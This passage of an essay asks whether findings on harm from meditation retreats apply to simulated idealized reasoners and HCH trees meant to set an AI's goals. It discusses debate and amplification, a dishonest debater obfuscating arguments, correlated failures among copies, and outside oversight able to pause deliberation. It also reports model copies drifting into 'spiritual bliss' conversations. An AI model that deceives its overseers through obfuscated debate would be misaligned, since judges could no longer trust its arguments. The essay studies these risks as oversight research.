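Ordinary mistakes can spread as well. Suppose that 99% of the answers at the bottom are right, and that each copy above is right only if all ten answers he receives are right. Then about 90% of answers are right one level up, 37% two levels up, and almost none three levels up (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Copies can prevent this by checking. If Hugh asked each sub-question in three different ways and took the majority answer, a 1% error rate would fall to about 0.03%, provided the errors were independent. The errors may well be correlated, since all three answers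 come from the same man. Christiano thought the crucial issue was whether checking removes errors faster than it adds them, and he expected that with enough care it would.

All of these remarks are intuitions about situations nobody has observed. The optimists mostly rely on the reasoner to notice and fix his own problems. Some people lose that ability on retreats, as did the young man who thought his Goenka course was a staged test.

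### Interest in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now pay much less attention to these hypothetical reasoners than to a practical idea that developed alongside them, which is to break a hard task into parts that a person or an AI can check. Two methods use this idea. In *iterated amplification*, developers train an AI to imitate a person who has copies of the AI to help, so that the AI approximates HCH. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2023, a participant in an online discussion said that public interest in both methods seemed to have waned. Christiano replied that work on breaking tasks down was part of the default approach at all the main AI companies, but he thought neither method was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He also pointed out that OpenAI's plan at the time did not depend on HCH giving good answers.

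As of late 2026, no leading AI company has publicly committed to taking its system's goals from the conclusions of a simulated person, and HCH seems to be mainly a reference point in theoretical arguments. Debate requires far less of the human, who is a real person judging short arguments and can go home afterwards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a known weakness of debate, which is that a dishonest debater can break a question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't find the flaw.

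## Does the evidence from meditators carry over to an idealized reasoner?

A person on a ten-day meditation course and a simulated person with centuries to think would both spend long stretches looking inward, but they have little else in common. A member of an HCH tree is even less like a meditator. In the table, the simulated thinker is the one in Christiano's 2012 proposal, and each member of the HCH tree has a day to think.

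| Feature | Person on an intensive retreat | One long-lived simulated thinker | One member of an HCH tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Days to months | Centuries or more | A day |
| Isolation | Silent, but among other people and with a teacher | Alone until he simulates company | Alone, apart from questions and answers from copies of himself |
| Sleep and bodily strain | Short nights, light meals, long sittings | Whatever the simulation provides | Those of an ordinary day |
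| Object of attention | The breath, sensations, passing thoughts | What is good, including what he himself values | Usually a narrow question about the world |
| Selection | Volunteers, whom some centres screen | One person of the designers' choosing | One person, copied into every position |
| Freedom to stop | Can go home, despite a promise to stay | Can stop only by answering | Finishes within the day |

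The last row matters because the simulated thinker can leave only by answering. If he becomes frightened or exhausted, his quickest way out is to give whatever answer he believes at that moment, and the AI would then act on it. When the woman in London left her retreat early, she went to hospital. She believed she had to die, but nobody treated that belief as a finding. A member of an HCH tree also finishes by answering, but his session lasts only a day, so he gains little by answering early.

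### Watching a thought and following it

Suppose a man remembers that he did not visit his mother in the last month of her life. On an insight retreat, he notices the memory and the tightness in his throat, and lets both pass. If he is trying to work out what he values, he instead asks whether he owed her the visit, whether he would have owed it to a friend, and what that implies about promises to the dead. If he is ruminating, he asks why he is always so selfish, finds no answer, and asks again.

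Some of the changes that meditators report in their sense of self seem closely tied to watching their thoughts. Someone who spends ten hours a day treating her thoughts as events that come and go may well stop feeling that they are hers. An idealized reasoner has to treat his thoughts as claims to accept or reject, which gives him constant practice in regarding them as his own. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, losing that sense of ownership is one of the retreat harms least likely to affect him; rumination is a more obvious danger.

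The best evidence about rumination comes from research on depression and anxiety. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* cites studies that followed people over time and found that rumination predicted who would become depressed and who would stay depressed. Rumination about a trauma predicted who would still have post-traumatic stress six months to three years later. These periods are longer than any ordinary retreat, though participants were going about their lives and not thinking continuously.

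According to a review that the same paper draws on, repetitive thought does harm when it combines negative content with an abstract style. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "What if I never get over this?" as an example of abstract thinking, because it concerns meanings and consequences and has no obvious answer. Its example of concrete thinking is "What can I do next?", because the answer is a step to take.

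By this standard, "What do I ultimately value, and why?" is about as abstract as a question can be. But it need not be negative, and a curious person might enjoy it. *"Looking inward," creativity, and well-being* discusses research that separates ruminative self-focus from intellectual self-reflection, a healthier habit that tends to go with openness to experience. If long abstract thought about values were harmful in itself, we would expect moral philosophers to be noticeably unwell. They don't seem to be, although their contact with colleagues and students and their time off may protect them.

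An idealized reasoner might slide from reflection into rumination for two reasons specific to his situation. First, he has to examine his own past, because what he has done is evidence of what he values, and some of it will be shameful. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* warns that an honest attempt at insight can go wrong when people judge themselves for what they find, especially in a low mood, when bad memories come more easily. Second, the reasoner may know that a powerful AI will act on his answer. He could then reasonably worry about getting it wrong, and that worry could recur every day for a century.

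Choosing a cheerful person would not remove the danger entirely, because even a very steady person will have bad moods over centuries. Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow found that dwelling on oneself worsened mood only in people who were already depressed, but *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* reports that later studies found a similar effect in people without a disorder after researchers put them in a bad mood.

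Psychologists disagree about what makes negative thinking harmful, and the answer affects how safe HCH would be. *Concrete vs. Abstract Processing in Repetitive Negative Thinking* describes the view that the harm comes from thinking abstractly, whatever the thoughts are about. If that view is right, HCH removes much of the risk, because it breaks large questions into small, concrete ones about things like staff hours and heating bills. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness* argues that concrete thinking is not enough to protect someone, and that how he feels about what he finds matters more. On that view, a copy of Hugh could still become very distressed if his narrow question were whether he treated his mother fairly.

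The contemplative practice closest to idealized deliberation is the analytical meditation of Tibetan Buddhism, in which the meditator reasons at length about herself and reaches a conclusion. *Comparative EEG analysis of Sutra and Tantra meditations* lists analytical meditation and focused attention as the two main groups of Sutra practice, the branch of Tibetan meditation that neuroscientists have studied most. A meditator might take the thought "he insulted me" and look for the "me" in it. She asks whether it is her body, her reputation or her stream of thoughts, and rejects each in turn. Once convinced that there is nothing to find, she rests her attention on that conclusion.

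There is very little evidence on whether analytical meditation harms people. *Report from a Tibetan Monastery* compares monks' brain activity during analytical and concentrative meditation, but doesn't measure harm. Among the troubled meditators in the Brown University interviews, Solomonova and colleagues found delusion-like ideas about equally often in each Buddhist tradition, so the Tibetan tradition's training in argument gave no visible protection. But Tibetan practitioners also do many other things, such as visualizing deities, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of analytical meditation.

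An idealized reasoner might also fail by reaching a conclusion about what matters and defending it honestly without ever living by it, just as the Tibetan monastics sincerely denied having a lasting self but still feared its destruction.

### From three months to a century

The best-studied long retreats last three months, and a century is 400 times as long. Some Tibetan practitioners stay on retreat for more than three years, but there seem to be no published rates of harm for them. Extending the retreat evidence to a long-lived thinker therefore requires a rule for how risk changes with time.

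At least three patterns of risk over a long retreat are plausible. The risk might stay the same from month to month. It might rise as strain builds up and odd ideas reinforce one another. Or it might fall as the person adapts, so that the first weeks are the worst.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that the chance of a breakdown in the first month is 0.1%. This figure is invented and does not come from any study. If *h*ₙ is the risk in month *n* for someone who has been well until then, the chance of at least one breakdown by month *N* is

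1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_N).

| Rule | Risk in month *n* | 3 months | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| Accumulating harm | 0.1% × *n* | 0.6% | 7.5% | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% |
| Adaptation | 0.1% ÷ *n* | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The rules predict about three, six and two breakdowns per 1,000 people after three months, and about 700, 1,000 and eight after a century. A study of 1,000 people could not reliably distinguish the three-month rates, and no study of three-month retreats has been nearly that large.

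The evidence is sparse and mixed. Solomonova and colleagues note that recurring brief psychotic states can develop into more lasting disorders if untreated, which supports accumulation. Shamatha Project participants became less prone to worry over their three months, which looks more like adaptation. But long experience did not obviously protect the meditators in the Brown interviews from delusion-like ideas.

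Retreat data could also make people seem to adapt when they don't. Suppose that one person in ten is vulnerable and has a 10% chance of breaking down each month, that the others have no risk, and that anyone who breaks down goes home. In the first month, 1% of the group would break down. By the twelfth month, the rate among those still there would be only about 0.3%, because most of the vulnerable people would have left. An idealized reasoner is one person, and if he is vulnerable, his risk in the twelfth month is still 10%.

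But a breakdown need not ruin the result. At a constant 0.1% a month, a thinker would have one about every 83 years. If each lasted a month, about as long as many of the treated episodes in the case reports, he would be well 99.9% of the time and could wait until he had recovered before answering. This assumes that he would recover without a hospital and know that he had been ill. Over a very long deliberation, a gradual change in his values may be a bigger problem than psychosis. It would be harder to wait out, because he would have no symptoms and no reason to expect his old values to return.

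The choice of rule also affects whether dividing the thinking among many people is safer. The ten-level HCH tree does about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or 36.5 million months. At a constant 0.1% a month, we should expect about 36,500 breakdowns, however the designers divide the time. Stays lasting days are much safer than stays lasting centuries if harm accumulates, but they are worse if people adapt, because every copy is then always in the riskiest period. The dated cases of psychosis on retreat favour short stays, since the first signs appeared only after about three to sixteen days.

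### What a simulation could leave out

A simulation could easily avoid sleep loss, a likely cause of psychotic symptoms on the harshest retreats. The designers could give the thinker a bed, regular meals and somewhere to walk. They couldn't just switch off his need for sleep, because an accurate model of a human brain would deteriorate without sleep as the real one would. If they altered the model so that it never tired, its judgments might no longer be those of the person they meant to consult.

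If lost sleep causes most of the severe harm on retreats, those cases give little reason to worry about a well-rested reasoner. But lost sleep may also act in combination with other causes, such as reduced sensory input, so the designers would have to consider the reasoner's surroundings too. A man alone in a bare simulated room with a computer would have less to see, hear and touch than anyone in a meditation hall, where people can still hear rain and smell food with their eyes closed.

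Isolation is the hardest strain to remove, since the simulated thinker has no teacher or fellow meditators. Solomonova and colleagues point out that the most common delusions are about other people, whom the person believes to be plotting against him, sending him messages or inferior to him. In people without psychosis, such ideas are associated with loneliness, social anxiety and the feeling that someone unseen is present. Some researchers therefore think that delusions arise partly from disturbances in social life. If they are right, a comfortable simulation with no company would leave an important cause in place. Isolated Danish prisoners showed no extra psychosis, which counts against this, but they were alone for a limited time and had guards. The simulated thinker could be alone for as long as he takes to build himself some company.

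The advisers he creates may not help much either. One Tibetan Buddhist in the interviews met a teacher in her inner world and let this figure guide her practice. She became increasingly unstable. Her actual teacher considered the guidance invalid and possibly dangerous, and she came to agree. The simulated thinker would have designed his own advisers, perhaps while already unwell, and could delete any he found annoying.

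A member of an HCH tree has an easier time. He slept in his own bed the night before, remembers talking to his friends, and is alone for no longer than someone who works from home. However, he consults only copies of himself.

### The same flaw in every copy

Designers could choose their reasoner much more carefully than a retreat centre chooses its guests. They need only one person, so they could reject thousands of candidates and choose someone with no psychiatric history, a calm temperament and experience of several long retreats. Some of the meditators who came to harm would have failed this screening. This is a good reason to expect the reasoner to face less risk than the average retreatant.

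Screening has limits, though. Solomonova and colleagues judged that only two of the 33 people with delusion-like ideas fitted the pattern of meditation worsening a previously diagnosed psychiatric condition. The project's exclusion criteria may have kept this number low, but many of the 33 would still have seemed like reasonable choices beforehand.

HCH would then copy the chosen person into every position, so every copy would share any weakness that person has. Suppose that one in 100 people who pass every test still has a hidden weakness, such as a tendency to become vindictive when thinking about cruelty. A tree of a billion different people would contain about ten million with this weakness, but the others could outvote them. In a tree of a billion copies of one person, the expected number is the same, but either every copy has the weakness, with 1% probability, or none does. If every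 copy has it, no vote can correct the resulting failures.

Even a partial similarity between copies greatly reduces the value of having many. If the errors in *n* answers have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging the answers is only as good as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a billion copies are worth two independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth ten.

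Nobody can measure this correlation for copies of a person, but one person can be asked the same question twice. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging one guess with another person's, or a third as much if the two guesses were three weeks apart. Copies of Hugh may be even more alike than one person at two different times, since they all start from the same moment in his life. They would differ mainly because they receive different questions, and a weakness in his temperament could affect their answers to many of those questions.

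Hugh's copies may also be too ready to believe one another. In the discussion of Christiano's post, cousin_it imagined that HCH might become irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Mystical-type experiences on retreat can leave similar convictions. A meditator who comes home with one may have a sceptical relative to question it, but a copy who receives such an answer knows it came from someone exactly as sensible as himself, and may accept it for that reason.

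One advantage of copying is that if the designers watch Hugh handle a thousand difficult questions well, they learn something about every copy, whereas they would learn little about one stranger from testing another. But the tests would have to include the kind of question that could unsettle him, and the designers may not know what that is.

### When a model imitates the reasoner

In practice, nobody can copy a person, so a real system would use a model that predicts what the person would say. Christiano defines a version of HCH in which an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. He notes that this differs from predicting the ideal HCH and would generally be less accurate. A model of someone who had thought alone for centuries would also have no writing by such a person to learn from, so it might portray him as serene when he would have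 broken down, or the reverse.

Language models sometimes drift when they talk to copies of themselves. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic describes connecting two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and by 30 turns most had moved on to profuse thanks and cosmic unity. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before reaching this stage. An April 2026 system card from Anthropic reports this "spiritual bliss" ending in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1, but in none of those from the 4.5 generation onwards. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in models from three other developers. They ran only five conversations per model and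 seem to have defined the state more broadly, so the findings may be compatible.

These conversations aren't evidence about human minds, even if they resemble a retreat. The models learned from human writing, including a great deal of spiritual writing, and can reproduce its language without going through what a meditator does. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that simple prompts led several models to claim experiences, and that in one model these claims depended on internal features linked to deception and role-play. The drift may come from feedback, with each copy returning a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, an explanation that Ko and Geiping (2026) discuss in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. The conversations are still relevant to how accurately a model can imitate a person.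 Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics and found that each model tended towards its own characteristic end state, whatever the topic. A model standing in for Hugh might do the same, and its answers could then drift in a direction that Hugh would never have taken.

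## What protects meditators, and could it protect an idealized reasoner?

Retreat centres, clinicians and Buddhist teachers already have ways to prevent or treat the harms of meditation, and the designers of an idealized reasoner could borrow some of them. The evidence for these methods is limited to short courses, interviews and case reports, because no known trial has randomly assigned people to retreats with and without a particular safeguard.

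### Choosing and warning participants

Baer and colleagues report that screening lists for mindfulness courses generally exclude people with psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder, suicidal thoughts, substance dependence, severe depression or severe social anxiety, and people going through a bereavement or divorce. Teachers can make exceptions, since courses adapted for several of these groups have had promising results. In one course for people with psychosis, teachers shortened the meditations and talked patients through them so that nobody sat in silence absorbed in their symptoms. Silent retreats instead involve long meditations with little spoken guidance.

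Some retreats, like Spirit Rock's month-long ones, select participants by experience. *Sleep-Based Brain Age Is Reduced in Advanced Inner Engineering Meditators* describes the eight-day Samyama retreat, whose applicants must prepare for at least 60 days with three to four hours of daily practice and a vegan diet. An interviewer checks that they have kept up their practice. Preparation may make long practice safer, but it also filters out people who quit after bad early experiences. A low rate of harm on such a retreat therefore wouldn't show that the preparation protected anyone.

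Asking about psychiatric history would probably have identified the woman in London who had a drug-induced psychosis six years before her retreat. Galvao de Oliveira recommends this screening, along with practices tailored to the individual and professional mental health support. But six of the seven patients Singh and colleagues describe had no psychiatric history, so screening for it would not have identified them.

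Screening also turns away many people who would have been fine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants have had a mental disorder, and 29% of them would have a particularly unpleasant experience, compared with 20% of the others. If the centre admitted everyone, 227 people (87 + 140) would have such an experience. Refusing all 300 would reduce this to 140 but exclude 213 people who would not have had one. A narrower question about past mania or psychosis might work better. One teacher told Lindahl and colleagues that people with a past history seem "extremely prone" to a manic episode on or soon after a course.

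Informed consent at least lets people decide for themselves. Salguero, in an article republished by NDTV, writes that many teachers and researchers now call for it, and that some experts want therapeutic meditation to carry a warning label. The best evidence for preparing people comes from Baer and colleagues' discussion of a mindfulness course for people at risk of suicide. In a pilot trial, the most vulnerable participants were the most likely to drop out. For the main trial, the researchers lengthened the interview before the course from 60 to 90 minutes and talked more about how each person would cope with the difficult parts. Dropout fell from 30% to 18%. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of interview, and dropping out is not the same as coming to harm.

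### Help during a retreat

Once a silent retreat has begun, the main safeguard is a regular interview with a teacher. At IMS, interviews take place every two or three days, whereas on a Goenka course the student has to ask for one. Repeated meetings help the teacher notice changes in the student. In an interview with Lindahl and colleagues, one teacher who was also a clinician said they might be unable to tell a spiritual experience from an illness in an emergency room patient they didn't know. But several teachers without clinical training said they were not equipped to handle serious psychological problems. One student had manic symptoms for several months before his teachers took him to hospital.

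Nobody knows whether more skilful teachers prevent harm. Baer and colleagues cite a study of mindfulness courses for recurrent depression in which ratings of teachers' competence did not predict any of the outcomes. But the study included only 15 teachers, all working within two closely standardized trials.

Research trials offer a model for closer monitoring. *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being* describes a trial in which researchers will ask participants every week about any adverse events they think meditation may have caused, and will assess how serious those events were. In the trial described in *Effectiveness of attachment-based compassion therapy to reduce psychological distress in university students*, the psychologist in charge of the groups will discuss adverse effects with a committee that includes a psychiatrist. Neither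 trial is designed to test whether the monitoring reduces harm.

The simplest response to trouble is to meditate less. In Tricycle's *a place to land*, an interviewee whom families call in a crisis says that symptoms can get stronger as people practise more and diminish if they back off. This is a good reason to stop, but no trial has compared stopping with carrying on, and some people find they can't stop. A woman on an extended retreat told Lindahl and colleagues that when she tried to stop, the mental habits she had trained continued on their own.

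Other meditators keep practising but change the technique. Buddhist texts contain many such remedies. Salguero describes "grounding", in which the meditator moves attention to the lower abdomen, the feet or a point deep in the earth. The Japanese monk Hakuin imagined butter melting on the crown of his head and oozing downwards, relaxing everything it touched. Masters and physicians also prescribed chanting, herbs, acupuncture and meditations meant to counterbalance the one that had caused the trouble.

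Some modern meditators still use these remedies. A mentor told a Zen student with a hot head, cold legs and frequent panic attacks that he probably had "Zen sickness", and the student found acupuncture and medication helpful. A man in the Tibetan tradition, who felt that his inner "wind" was stuck in his heart, stopped meditating, took Tibetan medicine and changed his diet. Someone who does all three at once can't tell which one works. Salguero considers it an open question whether the old remedies can help people today, and in 2026 he launched a research group, the Contemplative Challenges Collective, to study it.

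More sleep, fuller meals and ordinary conversation are easy to provide and unlikely to hurt anyone, but no trial has tested them on retreats. Sleep has the best indirect support, since sleeping less was enough to make healthy volunteers more paranoid. Company can help a frightened person check what is real. One meditator could not tell whether she was in her own body or in her reflection in the mirror, and feared she had gone crazy. Her husband pointed out that she knew it was an altered state.

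Referral to a clinician has the strongest evidence, because many trials have shown that antipsychotic drugs reduce psychotic symptoms in general. No trial has tested this in people who became ill while meditating, though the case reports describe several quick recoveries. Lindahl and colleagues note that early treatment may improve the long-term course of a psychotic illness, and that mistaking the illness for something spiritual can delay treatment. Help often seems to come late. According to the Tricycle interviewee, the callers are usually parents, often phoning from the hospital after things have escalated on a retreat.

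### People who don't know they are unwell

Most of these safeguards depend on the meditator to report a problem. A frightened meditator may do so, but a grandiose one may think he has never been better. The weekly question in the dose-response trial would not detect this, because a meditator who believes he has gained new powers, or who considers himself a saint like the one in the *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, would not describe that as an adverse event.

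Detachment can be even harder to notice, because it looks like calm. One woman in Lindahl and colleagues' study came to see her way of meditating as a habit of disconnecting from her body, though she said it had made her look like a "good Zen student" at the time. Another participant resisted a psychiatric diagnosis for years because he thought he just needed more practice.

Teachers can make the opposite mistake and miss a problem that the student recognizes. A woman doing Tibetan preliminary practices had such debilitating flashbacks of childhood sexual abuse that she struggled to continue. A fellow practitioner called the flashbacks part of the purification, and the woman felt that her community wanted her to get on with her practices. Lindahl and colleagues warn that a teacher or organization may choose the interpretation that protects its own interests.

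Staff can partly avoid this problem by recording signs that don't need interpretation, such as whether a student has slept and eaten. These are useful for detecting mania, but they would reveal much less about someone who sleeps and eats well and no longer cares about her children.

### The same safeguards in a simulation

Most of the safeguards have some equivalent for an idealized reasoner.

| Safeguard | Version for an idealized reasoner | Main difficulty |
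|---|---|---|
| Screening | Designers test many candidates | The tests may leave out whatever would unsettle him |
| Informed consent | The real person agrees in advance | He can't know what a century of thinking is like |
| Regular interviews | A fresh copy questions him every week | Both have the same blind spots |
| Stopping | He can declare himself unfit to answer | He may not realize that he is unfit |
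| Changing technique | He turns from his own motives to practical questions | Someone has to notice that he needs to |
| Sleep and food | A simulated bed, meals and daylight | The designers must model their effects accurately |
| Ordinary company | Simulated friends and relatives | He might be able to alter or delete them |
| Clinical referral | A clinician can pause the process | A simulated clinician may change too |

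To include the right to stop, Christiano's 2012 proposal would have to be changed so that the thinker could declare himself unfit and the AI would treat that declaration as no answer.

### Resets

No copy in HCH works long enough to accumulate months of loneliness or poor sleep, which is a safeguard no retreat can match. Designers could protect a long-lived thinker in a similar way by restoring him to his first-day state every week and letting him read his earlier notes.

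A reset would remove the strain but leave the reasoner's notes. Suppose Hugh writes one evening that he has seen beyond doubt that grief is pointless. The next copy won't remember the afternoon that led to this, and he can't see whether Hugh was restless or breathing strangely, signs a clinician might have noticed in person.

If each session has a one in 1,000 chance of adding a distortion that later copies accept, a chain of 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If each later copy has a 10% chance of noticing and removing a distortion, only about 1% of sessions will be working from one in the long run (0.001 ÷ 0.101), but a distortion that no copy of Hugh can recognize as one will stay for good.

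Copying allows a better experiment than anyone can run on a retreat. The designers could show the note about grief to 100 copies, keep it from another 100, and ask both groups the same questions. Any consistent difference between the groups would come from the note. The designers could also give copies Hugh's argument without his verdict. If few of them reached the same verdict, his certainty had probably been persuading readers more than his reasons had.

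### Copies that supervise other copies

In an online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one participant suggested a procedure for using copies to explore a risky line of thought. A supervisor locks many explorers in a secure room, where they follow the thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor reads it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while saying they encountered no idea that is dangerous to take in.

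Requiring every explorer to pass is a strong test if the explorers reason differently. If each of 100 explorers had an independent 5% chance of recognizing the danger, at least one would almost certainly recognize it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%). If they all reasoned in the same way, the chance would stay close to 5%.

A lie detector also catches only lies, so the young man who sincerely announced "I am!" in the meditation hall would have passed. The supervisor could follow the explorers' reasoning instead of waiting for their report, but then he would expose himself to the same idea, and he has the same weaknesses they do. If he watched only their behaviour, he might notice panic or sleeplessness but would miss a mistake that left them calm.

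### Comparing the first copy with the last

The designers of a simulation could save the whole person as he was on the first day and question him again a century later, instead of relying on a letter like the one Helen might have written.

They could ask the saved first-day copy and the current one the same 1,000 questions. Small differences in a person's day can affect his answers, so they would first need to measure how often two first-day copies disagreed. If those two disagreed on 3% of the questions, but the first-day copy and the century-old one disagreed on 30%, the thinker would clearly have changed.

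Questions with known answers could show whether some of that change was damage. If the older copy believed that birdsong contained messages for him, or failed at arithmetic he used to find easy, nobody should rely on his judgment. Answers to questions about values can't be checked this way, and each copy might reject the other's. The designers could ask the older copy to explain his younger self's objections, and ask the younger one whether the explanation was fair. A fair explanation would show that the older copy still understood what he used to care about, but he might have stopped caring for a bad reason.

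### Which safeguards need an outsider

Meals, bedtimes and scheduled resets can run automatically. Copies of the reasoner can catch slips in one another's reasoning and take part in the comparisons. But screening needs an outsider, because a copy is poorly placed to find a weakness he shares with the reasoner. An outsider also needs to decide when the reasoner is too unwell to continue, since he may not recognize it himself and his copies may find his conclusions as convincing as he does. His ordinary company also has to include people who would disagree with him.

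The outsider would need the power to pause the deliberation and withhold its answer from the AI. Watching is not enough. Staff on the Goenka course, for example, left the young man to decide whether to go to hospital. The outsider should also be independent of the designers, who might be tempted to call a strange answer wise after building a system around it.

If people actually ran the simulation, a clinician could manage the workload. A weekly one-hour interview for a century would take 5,200 hours, less than three years of full-time work. But in the 2012 proposal nobody runs the simulation, so a real clinician could never meet the thinker. The designers would have to include a simulated clinician in the definition, and reset or replace her often so that she didn't drift along with her patient. She could tell if he had stopped sleeping or was hearing voices. If he was calm, rested and sure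 that grief was pointless, she would be in much the same position as Helen's husband.
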